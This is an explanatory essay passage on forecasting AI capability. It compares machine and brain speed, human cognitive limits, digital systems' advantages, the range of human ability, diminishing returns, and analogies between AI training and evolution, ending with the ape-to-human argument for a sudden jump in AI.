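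The ratio also depends on the task. Erdil estimated that a language model wrote about 20 times faster than a quick human typist, while computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. A model can be made faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. A machine can also match the best people but work more slowly. In 1997, an ordinary computer could play chess as well as the top players, but only with orders of magnitude more time.

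The brain compensates for slow parts by using a vast number of them at once. Erdil estimates that it performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 chip, with a thirty-fifth of the power. But machines can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws a billion watts uses as much power as 50 million brains and could run about 1.4 million H100s, ignoring the power used for cooling and other equipment.

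Engineers could probably make AI run much faster if they were willing to pay for it. One of Erdil's readers proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take as many multipliers as there are in 310,000 H100 GPUs, but the reader thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would be more than a kilometre across, so even signals travelling at the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 steps per second, which is still 1,500 times a neuron's maximum firing rate.

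But even a real speed-up on this scale would not turn one kind of mind into another. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

### Limits that shaped human thinking

Thomas Griffiths, the advocate of resource rationality, is sceptical in a different way. He thinks people's limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence, including some of its strengths. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes three such limits: time, computation and communication.

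Limited time forces people to learn from few examples. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers to recognise one would not survive long enough to see them. People therefore rely on inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some conclusions over others before seeing the evidence. The time a person has left also affects how much exploring is worthwhile. If finding a better route to work takes an hour and saves five minutes a trip, the search saves time overall only for someone who will make the trip more than 12 times. Children have more trips ahead of them, so they should explore more than adults.

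Limited computation leads people to divide a problem into parts. For example, the fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube use methods that take about 50 moves, but these methods have clear subgoals, such as completing one side, and a short booklet can explain them. Mathematicians used a great deal of computation to show that any cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Go experts found some AI moves alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. The program had chosen those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

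People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have developed language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. Griffiths sees cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones knew, as a response to this limit.

He concludes that AI systems without these limits may lack some typically human traits and still be intelligent. This is a reason not to assume that a machine will be like a person with the restrictions removed. It doesn't imply that the machine will be less capable, since a program that solves the cube in 20 moves doesn't need a booklet.

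Current AI systems only partly fit Griffiths's account. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, but they also divide long tasks into subgoals, write plans and exchange messages in ordinary language. They learned some of these methods from human writing, and they need them because their computation is limited too. There are far more ways to carry out a long project than any computer could try, just as there are far too many designs to try in Moravec's account of evolution.

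Our limits probably don't all come from biology. Biology determines how tight they are, but any physical system has only so much time and computation. Griffiths points out that a space probe has limits much like ours, since it must act alone on little power while messages to and from Earth take minutes or hours.

### Six advantages of digital systems

A group based mostly at Google DeepMind has made the most detailed recent case that machines can go well beyond us. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which increase with more or better hardware:

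- They can take in and produce information much faster. A language model can read several books in seconds.
- With more computing power, they can think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- They can keep far more in working memory, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a different computer, including a better one.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned, and can pause or restore them.
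- Copies can share their experience directly, so what one learns can improve the others.

People have no real equivalent of exact copying. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A network connection of 100 billion bits per second could transfer it in under three minutes. At the speed of human speech, the transfer would take about 13,000 years. If a thousand copies each practise a task for one day, together they collect almost three years of experience.

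Copying an AI system is more certain to increase the amount of work done than to improve its quality. Identical copies have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss the same error in a proof. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the copies different training or tasks, but the copies can then pool what they learn less easily.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate how fast these advantages will grow. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Effective compute therefore grows by

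1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year,

which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For each AI system running today, developers could run more copies than there are people on Earth. If spending stopped growing, a fixed piece of AI work would still become about four times cheaper every year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand in ten years.

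These projections assume that past trends continue for another decade, and they describe the inputs to AI more than the results. Each more capable system may also need much more computation, which would leave less for running extra copies.

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that apply to any intelligence. No signal can travel faster than light. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, some problems need impractical amounts of computation, and no program can solve certain problems in logic. Many experiments can run only as fast as the physical processes involved.

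None of these limits is likely to stop machines near the human level. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could in principle power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP takes between 100 and 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed when he estimated evolution's computation, that is enough for 7,000 to 70,000 times as much computation as his figure for the brain. This supports Chalmers's view that human thought is far from the limits of physics, but it doesn't show how much better anyone would think with the extra computation.

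### The human range

Knowing how much people differ from one another helps in judging whether human ability is close to a ceiling. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. People usually imagine a line from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein almost beside him, and it continues far to the right. He reasons that both men's brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, so their designs differ very little. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he thought Einstein should be much further to the right.

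The dispute matters because some forecasters expect AI to go from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein almost overnight. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range looks wide when measured by what people can do. On most tasks, people perform at every level from complete failure to world champion. In one mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

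The history of AI also suggests a wide range of human performance in many tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at beginner level by 1957, but none was rated above the best human until 2006. Grace (2020) found a similarly slow rise in Go, reported in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The table also includes AI Impacts' estimates for draughts, the video game StarCraft, and recognising objects in photographs, the last taken from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

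| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Recognising photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Yudkowsky could be right about brain designs even though human performance varies widely. The best runners are much faster than the worst, although their bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts warns against inferring much from the variation in human performance, because harmful mutations would produce large differences between people even if a healthy brain were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design.

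Recent language models have moved through the human range much faster on some tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people and models on one scale using technical and scientific questions. It estimated that the best models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled people from other fields in early 2024 and experts in the subject in 2025. It had only two to four scores for most of the human groups, so the dates are rough. The tests also depend heavily on knowledge. On one set of difficult science questions, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while experts scored 81%. A system that has learned from the written record of every field can outscore an expert on such a test without being smarter in other ways.

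Chess provides a more direct test of whether human ability is a ceiling. If it were, programs should have stopped improving after they overtook the best players. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is the highest any person has achieved. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who is 676 points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−676/400)) ≈ 0.98

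points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. (The ratings come from separate groups of players, so the comparison is approximate.)

In some games, people can play nearly as well as is possible. In 2007 researchers worked out perfect play for draughts and found that it leads to a draw when both sides play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat a person who did so. The best human players already drew most of their games.

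AI systems have answered mathematical questions that human mathematicians had worked on for years without success. Genewein and colleagues mention several results from 2026. OpenAI's system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI-generated proof, which a computer has checked, settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed-ups that quantum computers can provide. In software, AI agents rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in less than two weeks.

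Current AI systems have clear weaknesses too. Genewein and colleagues say these systems still have trouble learning continually from new experience, handling very long inputs and planning reliably. AI systems can also fail at things ordinary people find easy. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out 8 of its 38 tests, including visual puzzles and questions about everyday situations, because the hardest tests for AI are often not the hardest for people. When it included them, the average person ranked above the experts, partly because ordinary people had mostly taken these tests, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

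This unevenness is a problem for the idea of a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence makes sense only if intelligences can be ordered along an axis. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly made the same objection with the example of squirrels, which can remember where they buried thousands of acorns. Forecasters can still talk about superintelligence without such a scale. They can compare people and machines one task at a time, and call a machine superintelligent if it is far ahead on nearly all of them. Mathematical results alone don't meet that standard, but they show that the best human performance is not a ceiling, even in a field that has attracted extraordinarily able people for centuries.

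### Minds and their surroundings

Kelly also objected to what he called "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone is enough to solve problems. The AI researcher François Chollet developed a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive for more than a few days. He also thinks most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Someone with an excellent brain who grew up before writing existed could not have done modern physics. Chollet infers that a better brain would achieve little more without better surroundings.

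Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that a moderate difference between human and chimpanzee brains has left humans in control of chimpanzees' future. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes this example as compelling but notes that it is a single case, and compares other species, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are almost certainly more intelligent than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill and eat them. Greater intelligence seems to produce dominance only when a species can also accumulate tools and knowledge.

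That supports Chollet, but it does not make superhuman AI unlikely. His argument is strongest against a machine that must discover everything alone. AI systems learn from civilisation's written knowledge, and developers can connect them to its software, laboratories and markets. If surroundings matter as much as Chollet thinks, developers can improve those too, by giving the systems better tools or more copies of themselves to work with.

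Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks people benefit from their limited ability to communicate. As Genewein and colleagues describe his view, people can process far more information than they can communicate, so they have to build deep models of the world and of one another, and summarise what they know in abstract ideas. A machine that can send huge amounts of raw data has less need for abstraction and may never develop it.

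Lawrence measures the difference with the ratio of processing to communication. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and behaviour conveys 10 bits per second, a person performs about 10^14 operations for each bit. An H100 performs about the same number of operations per second but can exchange about 7 × 10^12 bits per second with neighbouring chips, so its ratio is only about 140.

A language model receives far more text during training than it has room to store. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 amount to roughly 60 terabytes, while the largest version of the model takes up about 0.8 terabytes. The model cannot memorise everything, so it has to find patterns that summarise the text, as Lawrence says people do. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to give models some ability to reason with human abstractions, though they think it unclear whether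 this is enough. AI's results in mathematics, one of the most abstract subjects, count against the stronger forms of Lawrence's worry. His argument is more persuasive for abstractions that nobody has yet written down.

### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

Machines free of human limits could still improve slowly if each gain required much more effort than the one before. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the growth in the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

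Language models show diminishing returns of this sort. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used to train it. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a reduction of only 11%. If the relationship continued to hold, even the 10-billion-fold increase that Genewein and colleagues project for the next decade would leave about a third of the error.

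It is hard to say how much this matters, because a small reduction in error can accompany a large gain in ability. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation adds 200 points to a chess program's rating. The rating then rises linearly while computation grows exponentially. But every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 10-billion-fold increase in computation would turn even odds into 100,000 to one. The returns look small when measured in rating points and large when measured in odds of winning, and nobody has a natural unit for intelligence that would settle which measure to use.

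Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. His argument is much weaker against the claim that machines can greatly surpass people, because diminishing returns affect how soon a machine reaches a given level of ability and how much that costs, but they don't limit machines to roughly human ability.

The slowness of physical experiments is a more stubborn constraint. Suppose that a fraction f of a project consists of experiments that have to run in real time, and that AI does everything else s times faster than people do. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

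1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on laboratory work and trials, then f is 0.6. With AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, development would still take about six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. In mathematics, f is close to zero because a computer can check a proof without any experiment. This is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

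A better thinker might also need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky believes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, because humans evolved for hunting and arguing over the meat, not for science. He points out that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. Scientists spend most of their time collecting data and pursuing ideas that turn out to be wrong, but the insight may depend on both, so this calculation overstates how much time they waste. Even so, if AI chose experiments so well that the drug needed only three years of them, development would be more than three times as fast as it is now. Laboratories can also run many experiments at once, and computers can simulate some of them. But a trial to find out whether a treatment prevents disease ten years later would still take ten years, unless researchers found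 an earlier sign that reliably predicted the result.

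## Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

Cotra's evolution anchor is ten trillion times as large as her lifetime anchor, although both estimate the computation needed to build the same kind of mind. They differ because each compares training to a different biological process. Training an AI should take an enormous amount of computation if it is like evolving a species, but far less if it is like raising one child and somebody has already written the right program.

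### Three ways to match the parts

Some forecasters treat training as the counterpart of evolution. In this analogy, natural selection and gradient descent are both blind searches, and the trained network corresponds to the brain that evolution produced. Karpathy meant roughly this when he called pretraining "crappy evolution".

Others compare evolution to AI research. In their view, natural selection corresponds to the decades people have spent inventing network designs and training methods. A training run corresponds to the learning one brain does in a lifetime.

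A forecaster can also treat pretraining as inheritance. What people write depends on their evolved brains, their own experience and thousands of years of culture. A network that learns to predict their writing inherits some of the results of all three at once, which no animal does.

| Matching | Cost | Speed | Possible source of a sudden gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as training | Up to the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor, less whatever gradient descent saves | Slow until training produces a system that learns by itself | The system's own learning overtakes its training |
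| Evolution as research | About the 10^28 FLOP of the lifetime anchor, plus the cost of finding the right algorithm | Depends on when researchers find that algorithm | A new learning algorithm |
| Pretraining as inheritance | Enough computation to absorb what people have written | Fast for skills that people have written about, slower beyond them | A source of new knowledge besides human writing |

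### The genome's limit

Natural selection adjusts only the genome, which holds 750 megabytes (about 6 × 10^9 bits), far too little to specify every connection in a brain. The human neocortex alone has more than 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, or about 17,000 for every bit. The genome must instead encode general rules, such as which types of cell connect and how experience strengthens a connection.

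A trained network is much larger than a genome. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the precision DeepSeek uses for most of them, the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the genome. Another open model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026).

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this makes it hard to believe people are born with the equivalent of a pretrained model. He thinks evolution instead found something like good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings that programmers choose before training, and a loss function measures the error that training reduces.

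The comparison is rougher than it looks, because the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information a brain stores. A brain with 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. The genome is also much bigger than the program that trains a language model, so it has room for a good deal of built-in structure, as in foals, which can walk within hours of birth.

People bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task. The 2026 essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that ladders and monsters were no longer recognizable. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. But the players also had years of ordinary experience, so the experiment doesn't separate what evolution gave them from what they had learned since birth.

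### Death, foresight and borrowed knowledge

An animal's offspring do not inherit what it has learned, and most of that learning is lost when it dies. This loss is central to Pope's argument that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Developers can save a network's parameters and continue training from them. They can also combine what several networks have learned. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

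Researchers have some foresight, unlike natural selection and gradient descent. They found very deep networks hard to train because the slope of the error changed too erratically, so they added connections that skip some of the layers. They could see why this should help before they used much computation on it. So even if research is the right counterpart of evolution, the hundreds of millions of years that brains took to evolve are a poor guide to how long the research will take.

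Models learn from human writing, so developers don't have to repeat the evolution that produced the writers. This is probably the difference between AI development and evolution that matters most for the cost of AI.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The choice of matching also affects how to interpret one of the most striking differences between people and language models. As Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, which gives

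33 × 10^12 × 0.75 ≈ 25 × 10^12 words.

This is between 300,000 and a million times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need about 3.5 million years to hear them all.

If evolution was training, comparing the number of words a child hears with the number a model trains on is unfair to the model. The model starts from random numbers and has to make up for everything our ancestors' brains acquired, while the words a child hears only complete a process that began with the first neurons. Patel objects to this reading not only because the genome is small, but also because an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. Developers still hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a pretrained model to acquire.

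If training corresponds to a lifetime, the child and the model are doing the same task, and the gap between them shows how much worse our learning algorithms are than the brain's. A better algorithm could then produce a large, sudden gain from the data and computers that developers already have.

Language models train on far more text than a child encounters. If pretraining corresponds to what humans inherit through evolution, much of that gap reflects how much more the model learns. No 12-year-old knows contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. The useful test is to train a model on as much text as a child encounters and measure how well it performs.

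Children also learn from their senses, and whether this gives them more data than a language model depends on the unit used to measure it. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 1.2 × 10^7 bits per second, allowing for the overlap between them. Over the 2 × 10^8 seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that is 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child receives 15 times as much information as the model. Patel counts in tokens instead and puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood in the tens to hundreds of billions, at least a hundred times less than a large training set.

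People who are born blind, however, are as intelligent as everyone else, and so are people who are both deaf and blind, so vision can't be essential to learning efficiently from language. It also hasn't yet helped small language models much. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a contest that let entrants train on images as well as text, concluded that making good use of visual information was still a significant challenge.

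### Training with less text

That contest, the BabyLM Challenge, began in 2023. Entrants competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. On the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning design outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate a child's progress from simple sentences to complex ones, with little success.

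The result shows that a model can learn a great deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not that it learns as children do. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out that the models they reviewed usually went through their training text between 3 and 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Even so, the models generally did worse than people on tests of syntax. Most of these tests only measure which of two nearly identical sentences the model gives a higher probability, while people can judge a sentence by itself. Training on text that resembled what children hear improved results on some tests but not on others.

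Until recently, AI companies had little reason to economise on text, because more was always available. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation that developers use for pretraining quadruples. The simplest response is to reuse the same text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), research from 2023 found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly.

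Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to train on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. Under the standard method, networks that were too large or made too many passes over the text started to memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse. To counteract this, they used weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that both changes together would match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. When they gave an existing model further training on mathematics, averaging several networks trained on 4 billion tokens beat the normal method with 73 billion. The following March, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that its group of networks learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model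 learns from a billion.

Larger networks also need less data, which may help explain the brain's efficiency, since it has perhaps 150 trillion synapses. Patel used a well-known formula from DeepMind to work out how far this could go. It predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E, A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the term for parameters is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the term for parameters altogether. The term for data could then be 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error, so the network could manage with

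1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". The formula describes one family of networks, though, and nobody knows whether brains follow anything like it. It also implies a bigger saving for a network that is small for the amount of data it uses. This may be the situation of self-driving cars. Tesla's current on-board computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses, and the company may be making up for that with billions of miles of driving data.

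A five- or tenfold reduction accounts for little of a ratio of 300,000, but it shouldn't have to account for all of it, because much of the extra text teaches models things that children don't know. We can still only guess how much of the ratio remains after allowing for this.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that gave a network something closer to what evolution could have supplied. They first trained the network on moving patterns in a grid. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the network had to infer to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, which contained no language, the network learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. Training on the patterns also helped more than training on ten times as many tokens of web text. A modest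 amount of preparation can therefore make a network a better learner without giving it any knowledge of the world. However, the gain was far too small to explain the difference in learning efficiency between children and models.

### Engineers in place of evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for matching evolution to AI research. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he disputes the idea that an automated search will do most of the design work and produce a system that is generally intelligent by itself and whose designers can't say how it learns. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write, a lifetime's learning to training, and an adult's mind to the trained system. In this comparison, engineers do the design work that natural selection did in evolution.

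Byrnes argues partly from precedent. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves, and researchers likewise wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He explains this pattern by arguing that automated search works best for a program that needs little computation, so that the search can test it millions of times, and is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is one example. A learning algorithm is a poor candidate because it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and usually works on a few simple principles.

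Slow trials are a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy evolution directly. Suppose a candidate mind takes three months to train, and researchers test one at a time and learn only whether each is better than the last. In ten years they would get 40 results, or at most 40 bits of information. That is enough to choose one design from about a trillion, but the human genome holds 6 billion bits. So researchers would do better to study each result and work out what to change.

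Byrnes also expects designs found by blind search to run slowly. A network that needs to sort a list has to do it through matrix multiplication, which is far less efficient than running an ordinary sorting program. This argument is weaker now that models can write and run a sorting program.

He said the weakest point in his case was that training might produce a network that starts with broad knowledge and can extend it without further training, in which case the comparison with evolution might hold after all. He thought this unlikely because the two abilities compete. If training rewards a network for answering questions about a textbook, the network can do well by using knowledge it already has, which makes learning from the text less necessary.

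By 2025 Byrnes was predicting an alternative, a "brain in a box in a basement". He expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm that works more like the brain's and builds its own model of the world to plan with. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* quotes his view that human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. A typical chip of this kind, running at 10^14 FLOP per second, would take more than 150,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Byrnes bases his one-GPU estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, and treats the brain's efficiency with data as secondary evidence.

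The essay that quotes him argues instead that researchers already know roughly how to make machines learn from less experience, but that most of the methods use more computation. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a video game and plans inside it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did very badly on some of the others, including one where it scored 100 points and people score about 70,000. Byrnes answered in the comments that practice inside a learned model still counts as practice. He thinks that if a program needs 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, the larger number still matters for understanding how it learns.

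Driving is a cleaner test. Byrnes points out that no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, a car company would surely have used it. The essay gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That is much less driving than car companies use now, but several hundred times the 30 hours a teenager needs.

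### Do the differences matter?

The strongest reply to all this comes from Doomimir, a pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*. He accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection but denies that the differences affect the lessons he draws. When his opponent, Simplicia, mentions what people have learned from building artificial minds, he tells her, "You didn't build that." In his view, AI has advanced through more computation and better general-purpose optimisation methods, and gradient descent does the detailed engineering. Researchers can run the process without knowing what program it has built inside the network.

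Simplicia, who prefers to compare training with selective breeding, replies that people can understand a general method very well. The programmers who made computers good at chess knew how their search worked without having written down what grandmasters know. She also thinks developers have much tighter control than evolution did, because natural selection selected only for reproductive success, whereas pretraining compares a network's output with billions of examples of what it should be.

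Doomimir is right that researchers understand the learning rule much better than the network it produces. Nobody wrote the part of GPT-3 that picks up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. A search can therefore produce an ability to learn that its designers did not plan, which counts against Byrnes's confidence that people will always write the learning algorithm. This conclusion holds despite all the differences between gradient descent and evolution, because it depends only on a search that selects for results. Forecasts of cost and speed depend on much more than that, and Simplicia's objections fully apply to them.

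When Simplicia describes a language model as a predictor of human text, Doomimir objects that developers then train it with reinforcement learning. She answers that this extra training is fairly harmless as long as most of the model's ability comes from pretraining, which copies the steps people use to solve problems. She concedes that it would be different if the core abilities came directly from reinforcement learning.

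### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Comparing pretraining to inheritance fits current language models best. It explains why they needed much less computation than evolution, and why they became good at writing and programming long before they could do housework. Comparing evolution to AI research is a good description of where the models' designs came from. But since 2024 developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, the part of training most like natural selection, especially in mathematics and programming.

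Like natural selection, reinforcement learning rewards results without specifying how to achieve them, often over hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. It is slow for a similar reason, since a pass or a fail gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning still has to start from what the model learned in pretraining, but successful attempts can go beyond anything in the training text, so human writing doesn't necessarily limit what the model can learn. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the better the analogy between evolution and training fits, and the less reassuring Simplicia's answer becomes.

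Long reasoning also changes the comparison. With their parameters fixed, current models can work on a problem for many thousands of tokens, trying an approach, detecting that it fails and building on partial results. This is fully an inner process, and it is close to the possibility that Byrnes called his weakest point. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that a network with broad knowledge can extend it a long way without further training.

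DeepSeek's newest models can handle a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, as many as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. What a model works out during a session is lost when the session ends, unless the model has saved notes. In this respect a session resembles the life of an animal that cannot teach its young, but only partly, because developers can train the next version of the model on the most successful sessions.

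AI systems have also begun to take over some of the research. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks to find a faster way of training a small language model. The best human method needed 2,990 steps, and one agent cut this to 2,930, a 2% improvement. The agents could change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), the starting values and some of the settings. Byrnes had expected automated search to do this kind of tuning within a design that people had written. If an agent could replace the design itself, research would become an automated outer process like evolution, but it would start with most of what human researchers have published.

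## Does the change from apes to humans predict a sudden jump in AI?

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about 6 million years ago. Since then, humans have spread over the planet and visited the Moon, while chimpanzees still live in African forests. Some forecasters infer that a modest change to a mind can enormously increase what it can do, so AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little warning. Whether they are right depends on what made humans so much more powerful than chimpanzees, and on whether AI developers are likely to come across something similar.

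### Similar brains, very different results

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He imagined a sceptic watching the first hominids who notes that they share 95% of their genome with chimpanzees and so expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. That guess was reasonable but completely wrong, even though the two species' brains have nearly the same areas, with no dramatic differences in size.

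| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | About 390 cubic centimetres | About 1,350 cubic centimetres | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | About 28 billion | About 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | About 6 billion | About 16 billion | 2.7 |

The neuron counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who measured human brains directly and estimated the chimpanzee figures from the pattern in other primates. In 2016 they reported that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, holds about 8% of the neurons in the human cortex, the same share as in the other primates they examined.

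Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained why the two brains are so alike. Since selection cannot favour a mutation before it is useful, evolution has to build complicated machinery one step at a time. In a population of N, a mutation with an advantage of s takes about

2 ln(N)/s generations

to reach everyone. With a population of 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, this is about 1,800 generations. The 240,000 generations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees leave room for only about 130 such steps in a row, although many unrelated improvements can spread at the same time. Human brains are therefore unlikely to contain a very long series of inventions, each depending on the last, that chimpanzee brains lack. If a fairly short list of changes turned an ape into a scientist, a short list of changes to an AI might have comparable effects.

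Brain size alone doesn't explain the difference. Neanderthals' brains were at least as big as ours, and an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, though nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Yudkowsky thinks most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking with 19% of its energy instead of 20%, and more thinking had little further use, selection would favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

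He also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find. By his rough figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had been much harder than the one before, other apes should have nearly caught up while our ancestors were still evolving the next one. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows how much more intelligent each species was than its predecessor, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time.

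In 2008 Yudkowsky said only that the change from apes to humans "lightly suggests" a threshold. Five million years is enough time for many adaptations, and one may have led to another. Apes that could model other minds might have become able to model their own, which might have helped them develop language. Language could then have made politics possible, and politics would have rewarded those who could outwit the others. He also admitted that none of this might apply to systems that programmers design.

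### Culture as the rival explanation

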